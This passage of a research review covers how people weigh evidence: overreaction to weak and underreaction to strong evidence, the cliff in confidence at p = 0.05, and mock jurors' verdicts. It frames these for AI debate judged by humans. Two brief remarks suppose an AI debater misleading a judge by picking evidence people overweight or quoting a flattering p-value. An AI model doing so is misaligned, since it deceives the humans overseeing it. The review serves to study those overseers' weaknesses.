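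| Probability the evidence supports | Strength *S* | Perceived strength | Belief under the fitted rule | Perceived strength divided by *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.020 | 0.045 | 51.1% | 2.25 |
| 51% | 0.040 | 0.076 | 51.9% | 1.91 |
| 55% | 0.201 | 0.260 | 56.5% | 1.29 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.443 | 60.9% | 1.09 |
| 64% | 0.575 | 0.578 | 64.1% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.099 | 0.945 | 72.0% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 1.601 | 83.2% | 0.73 |
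| 95% | 2.944 | 2.000 | 88.1% | 0.68 |

Perceived and true strength are equal at *S* = 0.88^(1/0.24), or about 0.59, which corresponds to a probability of about 64%. People move too far on evidence weaker than this and not far enough on stronger evidence. The participants gave answers close to the curve at both ends. They treated very weak cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong cards as about two thirds as strong.

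This compression also affects any verdict based on a belief. Suppose the nurse who says yes at 80% had to infer the probability from evidence instead of reading it from a track record. If she followed this curve, her belief would not reach 80%, and she would not say yes, until the evidence supported a probability of 86%.

### Steepness near zero

The slope of the fitted rule is 0.88 × 0.76 × *S*^(−0.24), or roughly 0.67/*S*^0.24. Under Bayes' rule, the slope is 1 everywhere. The fitted slope is 0.67 at a strength *S* of 1, about 1.2 at 0.1 and about 2.0 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as *S* approaches zero. The first small piece of evidence therefore moves people's beliefs more than it would under Bayes' rule.

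Although the curve gets steeper without limit as *S* shrinks to zero, it has no jump, because perceived strength also shrinks to zero and the belief returns to 50%. The slope also grows slowly, by a factor of only about 1.7 each time the evidence becomes ten times weaker. The larger of the two deck sizes in the experiment was 1,665 cards, for which the smallest possible imbalance is 833 to 832. On the curve, a card from such a deck would count as more than four times as strong as it is, but the belief would rise only to 50.13% instead of the correct 50.03%.

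In the debate proofs' terms, a judge who followed this curve exactly would not be K-Lipschitz for any *K*, because the ratio of the change in her belief to the change in the evidence has no upper limit near 50%. But the ratio reaches ten only when the evidence is within about a thousandth of a percentage point of 50%. Over differences that a person could notice, it is about two.

For stronger evidence, the curve is flatter than Bayes' rule requires. Its slope falls below 1 at a strength of about 0.19, where the evidence supports a probability of roughly 55%. Between 55% and 64%, someone whose judgments follow this curve is still more confident than the evidence warrants, but further evidence moves their log-odds too little.

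All of this extrapolates the curve below the weakest evidence in the experiment, since no participant saw a card with a strength between zero and 0.02. The only data below that range come from 72 rounds in which the two decks were identical, and participants answered exactly 50% in 96% of those. Augenblick and colleagues also allow that people may ignore very weak information. The response would then stay flat until the evidence reached some minimum strength, and jump there.

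Such a jump would have to be small in the average, because the average belief is only about a point above 50% at the weakest strength in the experiment, but it could be much larger in individuals. Nine participants in ten might follow Bayes' rule perfectly, for example, while the tenth says 60% for whichever deck the card favors, however slightly. When the evidence supports 51%, their average answer would be 51.9%, exactly as on the fitted curve. The real answers were spread smoothly rather than piled up at one value, which rules out this simple version. But the spread would also be smooth if the size of the first jump varied from person to person. Each participant judged only about eight symmetric cards, too few to draw one person's curve.

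### Other starting points and a basketball game

Neglecting the starting odds causes no error when both decks are equally likely. In a follow-up with another 500 people, Augenblick and colleagues changed those odds by adding decks, so that the green deck had a starting probability of one half, one third or one quarter. Participants again gave weak cards too much weight and strong cards too little. After correcting for any misuse of the starting odds, the researchers found that participants gave a card with a strength of 0.05 about 2.8 times its proper weight. The figure was 1.5 at a strength of 0.20, 1.2 at 0.50, 0.86 at 1.25 and 0.76 at 1.75. The fitted exponent fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and the crossover moved to 68%. People slightly underused the starting odds when the card was strong, but not when it was weak.

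Questions about decks of 337 or 1,665 cards feel like math problems, so the third experiment used a subject its participants knew from experience. The researchers recruited 500 basketball fans and described moments in a hypothetical professional game. Each sequence began with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in a quarter and one team ahead by one point or five. The fans learned the leading team's actual chance of winning. They then read that the team with the ball had scored, or had missed and lost possession, and estimated the new chance. Each fan judged four events in each of the four quarters.

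The sports analytics site Inpredictable supplied the benchmark, using estimates based on past games. When the researchers measured the strength of evidence in log-odds, it depended almost entirely on how much time was left and surprisingly little on the score. For example, a basket that lifts a team's chance of winning from 50% to 60% has nearly the same strength as one that lifts it from 90% to 93%.

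The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight that the benchmark implied, and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it. They switched from overweighting to underweighting around the third quarter. The fitted curve, with a constant of 0.40 and an exponent of 0.41, is much flatter than the one for cards, possibly because a game is more complicated than a deck. Its crossover is at a strength of only about 0.21, enough to move an even chance to 55%, compared with 64% in the card experiment. The crossover is therefore not a fixed property of human judgment.

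Augenblick and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in market prices, where nobody knows the right probability. They used the fact that when someone updates a belief *p* by Bayes' rule, its movement (the sum of its squared changes) equals, on average, the fall in its uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). A belief that goes from 50% to 60% and back has a movement of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, but its uncertainty has not fallen. Correct updating can produce a reversal like this once, but repeated reversals are a sign of overreaction.

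Prices for options on the S&P 500 stock index imply probabilities for its future value. Months before an option expired, these probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty barely fell. In roughly the last ten trading days, they moved too little given how much uncertainty fell. Betting prices for about 260,000 sporting events showed the same broad pattern in many sports. Prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, but adjusting for risk in various ways hardly changed the result for options.

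### Knowing the direction but not the size

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by separating the direction of evidence from its strength. A participant who sees a spade can easily tell that it favors the green deck, but finds it hard to tell by how much. If she had no idea of the strength, her best policy would be to move her belief by the same moderate amount every time, which would be too far on weak cards and not far enough on strong ones. If she has a rough idea, she should still shade her estimate of the strength toward the middle, because she knows that the estimate is unreliable.

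In the mathematical version, the logarithms of the true strengths vary from card to card with variance σ_S², and the participant's estimate of each logarithm contains a random error with variance σ_e². If she allows for her own error correctly, the exponent in the fitted rule is

σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_e²)

An exponent of 0.76 implies that the error variance is about a third of the variance among the cards. The basketball fans' exponent of 0.41 implies an error variance about 1.4 times the variance among the events. Noise flattens the response curve here because the judge knows her impression is noisy and discounts it, even though she gives a rating and isn't forced to answer yes or no.

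Several results fit this account. The pattern was stronger in early rounds, before participants had practice, and among people who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning. When the two decks were not mirror images, which makes the calculation harder, the exponent dropped to 0.56. In the follow-up, people who were less sure of their answers also seemed to show a stronger pattern, but that estimate is less than two standard errors from zero.

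Participants whose weights varied more from card to card also showed a stronger tendency to overweight weak cards and underweight strong ones. This comparison is partly circular, because that tendency makes a person's weights vary even when their judgments contain no noise.

The researchers could rule out two other explanations. Nearly everyone answered 50% when the decks were identical, so people were willing to give that answer. The results were also similar when the green deck started at 33.3%, so people were not just moving to the nearest round number.

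The misjudgment also affected what people would pay for. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing, a card was worth its price only if it supported one deck with a probability of at least 57%. Most people bought at least one card even when that probability was 55% or 52.5%. When it was 73%, the best choice was to buy three cards, but 81% of participants bought fewer. Participants also reacted less to three cards that supported the same deck than to a single card as strong as all three combined.

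The explanation depends on people correctly judging which way the evidence should move their beliefs. Nearly everyone did so in the card experiments, though weak evidence sometimes moves mock jurors the wrong way. If people were unsure of the direction, by the same logic they would adjust their answers toward no change, and would generally underreact.

Other researchers put more weight on attention. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which people first form a simplified picture of the situation from its most salient features, then process the information imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction in complex environments. The card results point in the same direction, since the crossover rose from 64% to 66% with mismatched decks and to 68% in the follow-up with extra decks. But these shifts are small, and the follow-up used a narrower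 set of evidence strengths.

Inattention can also produce exceptions to this pattern. The strength of evidence often depends on several features, such as how accurate a source is and how many reports it has made. According to Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, someone who neglects one feature overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence, as in the card experiments, but someone who neglects several may overreact to both.

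How strongly people react to the same information depends on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreacted when they inferred a hidden state but overreacted when they revised a forecast. By analogy, the nurse might change her mind too little about whether a checking service is reliable, and too much about how many of its next 100 answers will be right.

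### Answers that cluster

The answers in the card experiments spread out smoothly partly because of how the experiments were designed. Augenblick and colleagues deliberately chose large, irregular decks so that participants would have no obvious number to choose. People shown 202 spades in 337 cards have to estimate, and their estimates differ.

When a problem contains only a few numbers, people's answers can cluster in several separate peaks because they attend to different numbers. Some answer with the starting probability, some with the accuracy of the new evidence, and some combine the two. Augenblick and colleagues cite Bordalo and co-authors (2023), who found this kind of clustering.

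Suppose a nurse learns that 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that a checking program has flagged this one. The program is right 80% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the answer is wrong is 50%. But in a group of nurses, some might say 20%, some 80% and some in between. Their average could be 50% even if few of them believe that figure.

Clusters like these make jumps more likely. If a new layout drew one nurse's attention from the first number to the second, her rating would jump from 20% to 80% even though the evidence was the same. Bordalo and co-authors also report this kind of instability, with people giving different answers to problems that have the same correct solution.

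Clustering also limits what the fitted rule can predict. If most people attend to the same part of the evidence, they will overreact to an item where that part looks impressive and underreact to an equally strong item where it doesn't. The rule then holds only on average over many items of the same strength. An AI debater trying to mislead a judge could choose items that people overreact to.

### Less certainty, less response

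The flattening extends well beyond cards. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) ran 30 experiments on decisions as different as how much to save, how much work to do for a given wage, and how far to support a policy that raises inflation. Each experiment varied one number that ought to matter, usually over eleven rounds. After every decision, participants said how certain they were that they had made their best decision.

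In 28 of the 30 experiments, people's decisions responded less to the facts when they were less sure of their answer, and the relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level in 24 of them. As people's stated doubt rose from 0% to 50%, the slope of their response curve fell by a third on average. Eight of the experiments had objectively correct answers, including one on belief updating much like the card task. In all eight, people responded too weakly overall to changes in the facts.

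A flat curve doesn't always mean a weak reaction. In 26 of the experiments, the decisions people were less certain about were higher than the others at the low end of the range and lower at the high end. Uncertainty moved answers toward the middle from both ends, as it did with weak and strong cards. Enke and colleagues suggest that this is also part of why people give distorted weights to stated odds in gambles.

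People had the least doubt, and their responses were steepest, near what the researchers call simple points, where the right decision is obvious. For example, a wage of zero is a simple point when deciding how much to work. In belief updating, the simple points are a signal that carries no information and one that is always right. This fits the card curve, which is steep at its start, where the card carries no information.

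Most of the effect came from the same person being surer of some decisions than of others. When Enke and colleagues used only each participant's average doubt, the drop in slope shrank from 33% to about 9%, so consistently careless participants don't explain most of the flattening. Raising the stakes tenfold in five of the experiments made no meaningful difference.

In two follow-up experiments, Enke and colleagues had participants first decide what they would do at very low and very high values, a comparison that might have helped them see how much the number should matter. The results were mixed. In the main experiments, participants considered each case on its own, and a single number varied along a continuous range. The researchers did not study cases in which a small change moves something into a different category, where they think people may respond too much instead of too little.

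## Researchers reading p-values: confidence that drops at 0.05

The card experiments used decks of irregular sizes so that no number would stand out. Researchers reading statistical results, however, have been trained to look for one number, 0.05. Since 1963, psychologists have repeatedly shown researchers p-values on either side of 0.05 and recorded how far their confidence drops.

### P-values and Bayes factors

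Suppose patients in a trial do better on a new drug than on a placebo. The *p-value* is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing. A small p-value means that the data fit badly with the assumption that the drug does nothing. Researchers often misread the p-value as the probability that this assumption is true.

By convention, a result with p below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". The cut-off makes sense as a rule for deciding when to announce an effect. A researcher who follows it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of trials of useless drugs. But the rule gives her no reason to be much more confident at 0.049 than at 0.051. *Hypothesis testing and confidence interval misinterpretations among psychology researchers and students* argues that a drop in confidence at 0.05 is unwarranted because moving the cut-off from 0.04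 to 0.06 would add two false alarms per 100 useless drugs, the same number as moving it from 0.20 to 0.22.

The convention persists even when researchers report confidence intervals instead of p-values. Slides from the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance, or ACTA (2026), reproduce a 2020 exchange with the medical journal JAMA. The researchers had reported a relative risk of 1.05 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.10. A *95% confidence interval* is the range of effects that the data don't reject at the 0.05 level. Here it ran from no difference to a 10% increase in risk. The editor replied that the p-value was "presumably slightly above .05" and asked the researchers to state it.

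Results with p-values above 0.05 can still carry some evidence. *Area under the likelihood curve as a measure of evidential weight* examined 1,108 medical meta-analyses with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20, and in almost all of them the evidence favored one direction of effect. Some lean in one direction is expected because an estimate is hardly ever exactly zero, and the effects were typically small. Still, a reader who treats all of these results as "no effect" discards information.

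A *Bayes factor* measures evidence more directly. It is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. A Bayes factor of 3 triples the odds that the effect exists. To calculate one, a researcher has to assume something about how large the effect would be.

### Who produces the drop in the average

In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito asked nine psychology faculty members and ten graduate students to rate their confidence in results with 14 different p-values, from 0.001 to 0.90. The scale ran from 0 (no confidence) to 5 (extreme confidence). Rosenthal and Gaito concluded that confidence dropped abruptly just past 0.05, and the name "cliff effect" comes from their work.

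Part of the evidence for a sudden drop in confidence at 0.05 was weak. The Research reports that 84% of the participants lost more confidence between p-values of 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15, but this would also happen if confidence fell quickly at first and then leveled off, with no jump anywhere. The stronger evidence is that participants believed in an effect about as strongly at 0.05 as at 0.03, and lost confidence only above 0.05.

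A replication with 20 people the following year reported no cliff. Rosenthal and Gaito obtained the fuller results and found that confidence was higher at 0.05 than at 0.03. They noted that the replicators had dismissed one of the original paper's findings as nonsignificant because its p-value was 0.06. Surveys of 51 people in 1972 and 85 academic psychologists in 1986 found drops at the customary cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.10, and the 1972 survey also found one at 0.01, another customary cut-off.

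These studies mostly relied on averages, which can hide individual jumps or make a few people's jumps look like everyone's. Jacques Poitevineau and Bruno Lecoutre repeated the experiment with 18 psychology researchers and published the individual results in 2001. *An experimental study of the uses and misuses*, an earlier account of the same work by Lecoutre, Poitevineau and Lecoutre, describes three kinds of curve. Confidence fell along a smooth exponential curve for ten people and in a straight line for four. The other four were all-or-none readers, who had very high confidence below 0.05 and almost none above it. If those four fell from nearly 100% confidence to nearly zero and nobody else's confidence changed, the average would still drop by about 22 percentage points. Lecoutre and her co-authors concluded that this minority was largely responsible for the cliff.

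With only 18 people, it was hard to say how common such readers are. In *Dichotomous thinking*, Lai (2010) surveyed 172 researchers who had published in psychology or medicine. They rated the strength of evidence from 0 to 100 for eight p-values, including 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Lai divided each person's drop between 0.04 and 0.06 by the average of their drops from 0.02 to 0.04 and from 0.06 to 0.08. The ratio is 1 if the ratings fall in a straight line and about 0.8 if they follow the logarithm of p. A much higher ratio suggests a sudden drop at 0.05, which makes this a better test than the 1963 comparison.

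Lai used the ratio and the overall shape of each curve to class seven of the 172 researchers as all-or-none and another 29 as having a moderate cliff, meaning a steep drop at 0.05 with a gradual decline elsewhere. Together they made up 21% of the sample. Another 58% declined smoothly, and the remaining fifth fitted none of the patterns. So the drop comes from a minority, as Poitevineau and Lecoutre had argued, but most of that minority had a milder drop than the all-or-none readers.

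Milder jumps may also explain the results of a study of 65 Dutch doctoral students by Rink Hoekstra, Addie Johnson and Henk Kiers (2012). The students' average estimate of the probability of an effect fell about 6.5 points when the p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.04, then about 14 points, from about 85% to 71%, when it rose from 0.04 to 0.06. If all-or-none readers were as rare among the students as in Lai's sample, they could account for only about four of those 14 points.

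### The same data as a p-value or a Bayes factor

If people react to the number 0.05 rather than to the evidence, the jump should shrink when the same evidence is presented as a different number. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing researchers' degree of dichotomous thinking*, tested this with ten imaginary results from an experiment with 250 people in each of two groups. They expressed each result as both a p-value and a Bayes factor. The last column below adds the belief that each Bayes factor would justify in someone who started at 50%.

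| P-value | Bayes factor for an effect | Belief in an effect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22.65 | 95.8% |
| 0.002 | 12.01 | 92.3% |
| 0.004 | 6.41 | 86.5% |
| 0.008 | 3.45 | 77.5% |
| 0.016 | 1.87 | 65.2% |
| 0.032 | 1.03 | 50.7% |
| 0.065 | 0.57 | 36.3% |
| 0.131 | 0.32 | 24.1% |
| 0.267 | 0.18 | 14.9% |
| 0.543 | 0.09 | 8.3% |

The p-value roughly doubles at each step, and the Bayes factor falls by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. The evidence, measured in log-odds, therefore weakens by nearly the same amount at every step, including the one that crosses 0.05. That step lowers the belief by 14.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 14.5-point drop at the step before it.

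The p-value and the Bayes factor can also give very different impressions of the same study. A result with p = 0.032 and a Bayes factor of 1.03 is statistically significant, yet the data are about equally likely under the null and alternative hypotheses. In an AI debate about such a study, a debater who wanted it to look convincing would quote the p-value, and the opponent would quote the Bayes factor.

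Muradchanian and colleagues wrote to 5,399 researchers who had published in 20 leading social and behavioral science journals. They kept the 139 who finished the survey and were at least somewhat familiar with both p-values and Bayes factors. Each participant saw ten values of one measure, either all on one page in order or one per page in random order, and for each value rated their belief in a positive effect from 0 to 100. Two members of the research team then sorted the 139 individual curves without knowing which condition each came from.

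| Shape of the individual's curve | P-values, one page | P-values, separate pages | Bayes factors, one page | Bayes factors, separate pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate cliff | 11 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradual decline | 22 | 19 | 30 | 23 |
| Unclassifiable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Among the curves they could classify, Muradchanian and colleagues found a cliff in 27 of 68 (40%) when the evidence came as p-values and in 7 of 60 (12%) when it came as Bayes factors. The data were 140 times more probable if the true proportions differ than if they are the same. The difference has a 95% probability of being between 13 and 41 percentage points (the 95% credible interval).

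Muradchanian and colleagues also suspected that people might suppress a cliff if they could see all their answers together. Cliffs appeared in 21 of 63 curves (33%) when the values were on separate pages and in 13 of 65 (20%) when they were on the same page. That difference could easily be due to chance. The Bayes factor was 0.81, close to the neutral value of 1, and the researchers stopped recruiting when they calculated that even 200 participants could provide only moderate evidence that the layout made no difference.

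The study's 139 participants were only 2.6% of the people contacted, and many others replied that they didn't know how to interpret Bayes factors, so the 40% is a poor estimate for researchers in general. The comparison between p-values and Bayes factors is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

Sorting the curves also required judgment. The two coders agreed on 113 of the 139, or 81%, and settled the rest by discussion. Because most curves declined gradually, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65%. Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance, was 0.47, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the coders didn't know which condition each curve came from, so random sorting errors would tend to hide a difference between conditions rather than create one.

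The 11 unclassifiable curves are more of a concern, because eight of them came from people who saw Bayes factors on separate pages. Some had large bumps or rises, and two were flat. People may have struggled to judge an unfamiliar number consistently when the numbers came in random order, and that noise could have hidden some cliffs. But even if all nine unclassifiable Bayes-factor curves were cliffs, the total would be 16 of 69 (23%), against 27 of 70 (39%) for p-values, so a little over half of the gap would remain.

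The rating scale also had no obvious place for someone who leaned neither way, because its midpoint meant "somewhat convinced that there is a positive effect". Each person saw only one kind of number, so the study can't show whether the people whose confidence dropped abruptly at 0.05 would have responded smoothly to Bayes factors.

The most natural explanation is that researchers have spent years treating 0.05 as a pass mark and have no equally familiar threshold for Bayes factors. If so, their advantage might not last. Muradchanian and colleagues expect that cliffs could become more common as researchers get used to Bayes factors. McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, argue that Bayes factors, confidence intervals and new p-value cut-offs leave the underlying problems unresolved.

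### Judging a drug and choosing one

Confidence ratings don't show what researchers would do with the evidence. McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, gave members of journal editorial boards short summaries of imaginary studies and varied only the p-value. In one summary, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The board members first judged whether a new patient would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on Drug A than on Drug B, or whether nobody could tell. They then chose the drug they would want for themselves or said they had no preference.

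Of 64 editors on the boards of two psychology journals, 56 judged that Drug A gave the better chance when p was 0.01. When p was 0.26, only 16 did, and most of the others said that nobody could tell. The editors' choices between the drugs changed much less. 59 chose Drug A at 0.01 and 39 chose it at 0.26, a drop of 31 percentage points, compared with 63 for the judgments.

McShane and Gal suggest that a personal choice makes people ask which drug is better instead of whether the result is significant. Another explanation is that an editor may think the evidence settles nothing and still take Drug A, because it is the better bet and has no added drawback. McShane counters that both questions concern the same chance of recovery, so the two answers are inconsistent. The disagreement depends on how strictly one reads "cannot be determined".

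Because 0.01 and 0.26 are so far apart, the drop in these judgments can't show whether opinion jumps at 0.05 or shifts gradually. A purely descriptive question gives clearer evidence that the p-value distracts people. The imaginary patients in one group lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and those in the other lived 7.5. The board members of *Psychological Science* picked the best summary of the results. When p was 0.01, 87% said the first group tended to live longer, but only 17% did when p was 0.27, although the averages hadn't changed. Critics called it a trick question, since people who see a p-value may think they are being asked about patients in general. McShane and Gal reply that this is their point. Other groups of researchers showed a similar drop even when the answer choices began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study".

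A survey by Rolf Ulrich and Jeff Miller (2018) used p-values much closer to the cut-off. They asked 1,200 psychologists whether a doctoral student should submit a result for publication at once or repeat the experiment first. Each person saw one of four p-values. Among experimental psychologists, the share who favored immediate submission rose from 10% at 0.0532 to 35% at 0.0432, and only slightly more at 0.0232 and 0.0132. Among German psychologists recruited from a professional society, it rose almost steadily as p fell from 0.0532 to 0.0232. The size of the jump seems to vary between communities as well as individuals. Because each person answered only once, the results don't show which psychologists have fixed cut-offs and which waver.

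### Statistical training

McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, found that statisticians also tend to interpret evidence according to which side of 0.05 it falls on. They see the heavy emphasis on significance tests in academic training as a likely cause. Muradchanian and colleagues predict more cliffs among people with less statistical expertise, but the evidence mostly goes against this prediction.

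Lecoutre and colleagues compared 20 psychology researchers with 25 statisticians from drug companies. Both groups read about a drug trial and were given a standard for how large an effect doctors would care about. The size of the effect and the result of the significance test sometimes conflicted. The two groups behaved similarly overall, and the statisticians made mistakes too, especially with nonsignificant results. The psychologists were more easily swayed by a significant result, and nearly half of them then ignored the standard for a worthwhile effect.

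*Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (Helske, Helske and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on graphs in which confidence dropped more at 0.05 among the 21 participants from statistics and machine learning than among participants from any other field. The group is small, and the comparison can't separate the effect of training from other differences between people in different fields. But statistical expertise evidently doesn't protect against the drop, and people who use a convention every day may follow it more closely.

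### Graphs that soften the drop

Helske and colleagues showed 113 researchers the results of an imaginary trial of a drug that might increase body weight. The participants moved a slider from "zero confidence" to "full confidence" that it did. Each participant saw eight results, with p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 among them, in each of four formats:

- **Text:** the p-value, the average and the limits of the 95% confidence interval.
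- **Plain interval:** a vertical line with a bar at each end of the 95% confidence interval.
- **Gradient plot:** a solid block for the 95% interval, with color that fades out beyond it.
- **Violin plot:** the same fading color in a shape that narrows away from the average.

Between p = 0.04 and p = 0.06, average confidence fell by 19 points out of 100 with text and by 23 with the plain interval, but by 10 with the gradient plot and 13 with the violin plot. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, the estimated drops were 29 points for the plain interval and 15 each for the gradient and violin plots.

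The plain interval did worst even though it contains no p-value. Its end bar crosses zero when p rises above 0.05, so the cut-off is easy to see. Lai had also found cliffs in 32% of 86 researchers who saw confidence intervals, but those researchers came from a separate group and Lai had not assigned the formats at random. Participants in the experiment by Helske and colleagues still ranked the plain interval among their favorite formats, along with the violin plot, and liked the text least.

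With the plain interval, the middle 95% of participants ranged from a 5-point rise in confidence to an 84-point drop. Some of that spread is probably noise in individuals' ratings, because each person rated each result only once in each format. The wording of the instructions may also have mattered, because they described the low end of the slider as having no confidence "in claiming a positive effect". A researcher may feel that the rules of her field forbid that claim at p = 0.06 even if her belief has barely changed.

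Many participants came from circles that openly criticize the 0.05 convention, so Helske and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower limit for scientists in general.

In a second experiment, with 37 researchers, the drop was much smaller. This time the graphs showed separate intervals for a treatment group and a control group. Average confidence fell by 7 points with plain intervals, 6 with a violin plot divided into distinct bands, and 1 with each of the other two displays. The sample was small, and a few people with very large drops accounted for much of the result for the banded plot.

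The cut-off is also much harder to find in a graph of two intervals. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant, and many researchers don't know how much overlap to allow. The Research describes a study in which psychologists had to move one interval until its difference from another was just significant at 0.05. Only 15% placed it between the positions for p = 0.025 and p = 0.10. Someone who wrongly thinks two equally wide intervals must not overlap at all is using a cut-off of about 0.006, so comparing their responses at 0.04 and 0.06 would miss their jump. But the full response curves in the second experiment looked roughly straight, which suggests that most of the jumps had disappeared rather than moved.

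## Mock jurors: the same probability, different verdicts

A juror's verdict can change even when her opinion of the facts has not. The psychologist Gary Wells demonstrated this in 1992 by asking *mock jurors*, people who act as jurors in an experiment, to decide a lawsuit over a dog's death.

Mock jurors judged a case in which a woman saw a bus run over her dog but couldn't tell which company owned the bus. Some learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic on that road and the Gray Bus Company for the other 20%. Others heard from an attendant who had logged a blue bus on the road at the time, and from a second witness who said the log was wrong 20% of the time. Both groups put the chance that a blue bus had hit the dog at 80% on average. But 67.1% of the people who heard about the log found Blue Bus liable, compared with 8.2% of those who heard about the traffic.

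An American civil claim usually has to be more likely than not, so 80% should be plenty. A stricter cut-off doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups either. If everyone used the same cut-off, only 8.2% of the traffic group would have been above it. For that group's average belief to reach 80%, the cut-off would have to be at least 78%, with nearly everyone else just below it. Two thirds of the other group would have to be above the same cut-off, even though their average belief was the same.

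### Why the verdicts differ

Wells also tried evidence from tire tracks. In one version, an official testified that the tracks matched 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of Gray Bus's. In the other, he said he believed that a particular blue bus had hit the dog, based on a matching technique that is right 80% of the time. Participants again gave an average probability of about 80% in both versions, but they tended to find Blue Bus liable only when the official stated a belief.

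Wells proposed that jurors reason backward from the fact to the evidence. If a gray bus hit the dog, the attendant's log and the official's belief are both wrong. The traffic figures and the percentages of matching tires are correct whichever bus hit the dog, so jurors set them aside.

In *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) replicated the effect and offered another explanation, that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the other company's bus hitting the dog. In one version, the official said he believed Blue Bus was responsible but admitted under cross-examination that it could have been a gray bus. Participants gave the same probability as before, yet fewer found Blue Bus liable. Wells's account has trouble explaining this, since the official's claim would still be wrong if a gray bus had hit the dog.

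Some jurors may think it unfair to hold a company liable on odds alone. Hal Arkes and colleagues (2012) found that people who agreed that this was unfair were much more likely to side with Blue Bus. They also found that adding a witness whose testimony was discredited under cross-examination changed verdicts without changing the stated probability.

Courts have taken a similar view. In 1945 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a ruling in favor of a bus company, reasoning that liability could not rest on mathematical chances alone. So the mock jurors may have been applying a defensible rule rather than making a mistake, even though their verdicts depended on something besides the probability. The nurse who knows only a checking service's track record also has a bare statistic. She might refuse to approve an answer on an 80% record, yet approve it if a colleague who is right 80% of the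 time told her that this answer was correct.

### Reasonable doubt as a cut-off

In a criminal trial, the cut-off ought to depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If convicting an innocent person is *R* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the expected harm is lowest when jurors convict only if the odds of guilt exceed *R* to 1. As a probability, the cut-off is

*R*/(*R* + 1)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If *R* is 10, as this ratio suggests, the cut-off is 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, which is roughly the civil standard.

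Courts rarely give jurors a number for "beyond a reasonable doubt", and even judges disagree about what it should be. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported a poll of the federal trial judges in his New York district. Their figures ran from 76% to 95%, or values of *R* from about 3 to 19. If the evidence just satisfies the most lenient judge, the strictest one needs a further item that is six times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent.

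Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) tested whether the wording of the standard of proof affects verdicts in civil cases. The usual legal definitions of three standards, from "preponderance of the evidence" to "beyond a reasonable doubt", did not produce the intended differences in verdicts. When the researchers stated the standards as probabilities of 51%, 71% and 91%, participants found for the plaintiff less often as the number rose. A juror who hears only the legal phrase has to choose her own cut-off, so twelve jurors who all think a defendant is 85% likely to be guilty can still split on the verdict.

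### Adding evidence item by item

The bus cases hold the probability constant and change the kind of evidence. *Modelling the effects of crime type and evidence on judgments about guilt* (Pearson, Law and colleagues, 2018) varied the amount of evidence. Each participant read 33 short accounts of crimes, from shoplifting to murder, and rated the strength of the case against the accused from 0 to 100. A computer chose the evidence for each crime at random from 18 combinations of physical evidence, witnesses and criminal record.

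| What the participant learned | Average points added to case strength |
|---|---|
| The accusation and a description of the crime | about 20 |
| A DNA match | about 30 |
| Other physical evidence, such as a fingerprint | about 30 |
| An eyewitness identification | about 20 |
| An earlier conviction for a related crime | about 10 |
| An earlier conviction for an unrelated crime | about 5 |

These estimates come from 360 people recruited online. The accusation added 6 to 27 points depending on the crime, and generally added more for more serious crimes. For law students, practicing lawyers and prosecutors, the accusation added roughly nothing, and the evidence had somewhat more weight.

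Participants' ratings rose roughly in a straight line as the evidence accumulated. This is weak support for smoothness, because the weight of each item was fitted to make the ratings add up as well as possible. Each item also changed the evidence by a large amount. Nobody compared fingerprints of slightly different quality, so a jump between two similar pieces of evidence would not have shown up.

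If the ratings were probabilities, participants would have severely underrated DNA. Moving from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds of guilt by four, whereas a good DNA match can be millions of times more likely if the sample came from the accused than if it came from a stranger. Some of that gap is reasonable, since people can leave DNA somewhere without committing a crime there. But participants gave fingerprints, hairs and fibers nearly the same weight as DNA, even though those methods are less reliable.

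For the verdicts, Pearson and colleagues asked 95 people whether each accused person was guilty. They plotted the share of guilty votes for each combination of crime and evidence against its average rating of case strength. Ten extra points of rated strength changed the share of guilty votes little when a case was very weak or very strong, and much more in between. Like the nurses' group curves, this curve can't show whether people had different fixed cut-offs or whether each person was inconsistent.

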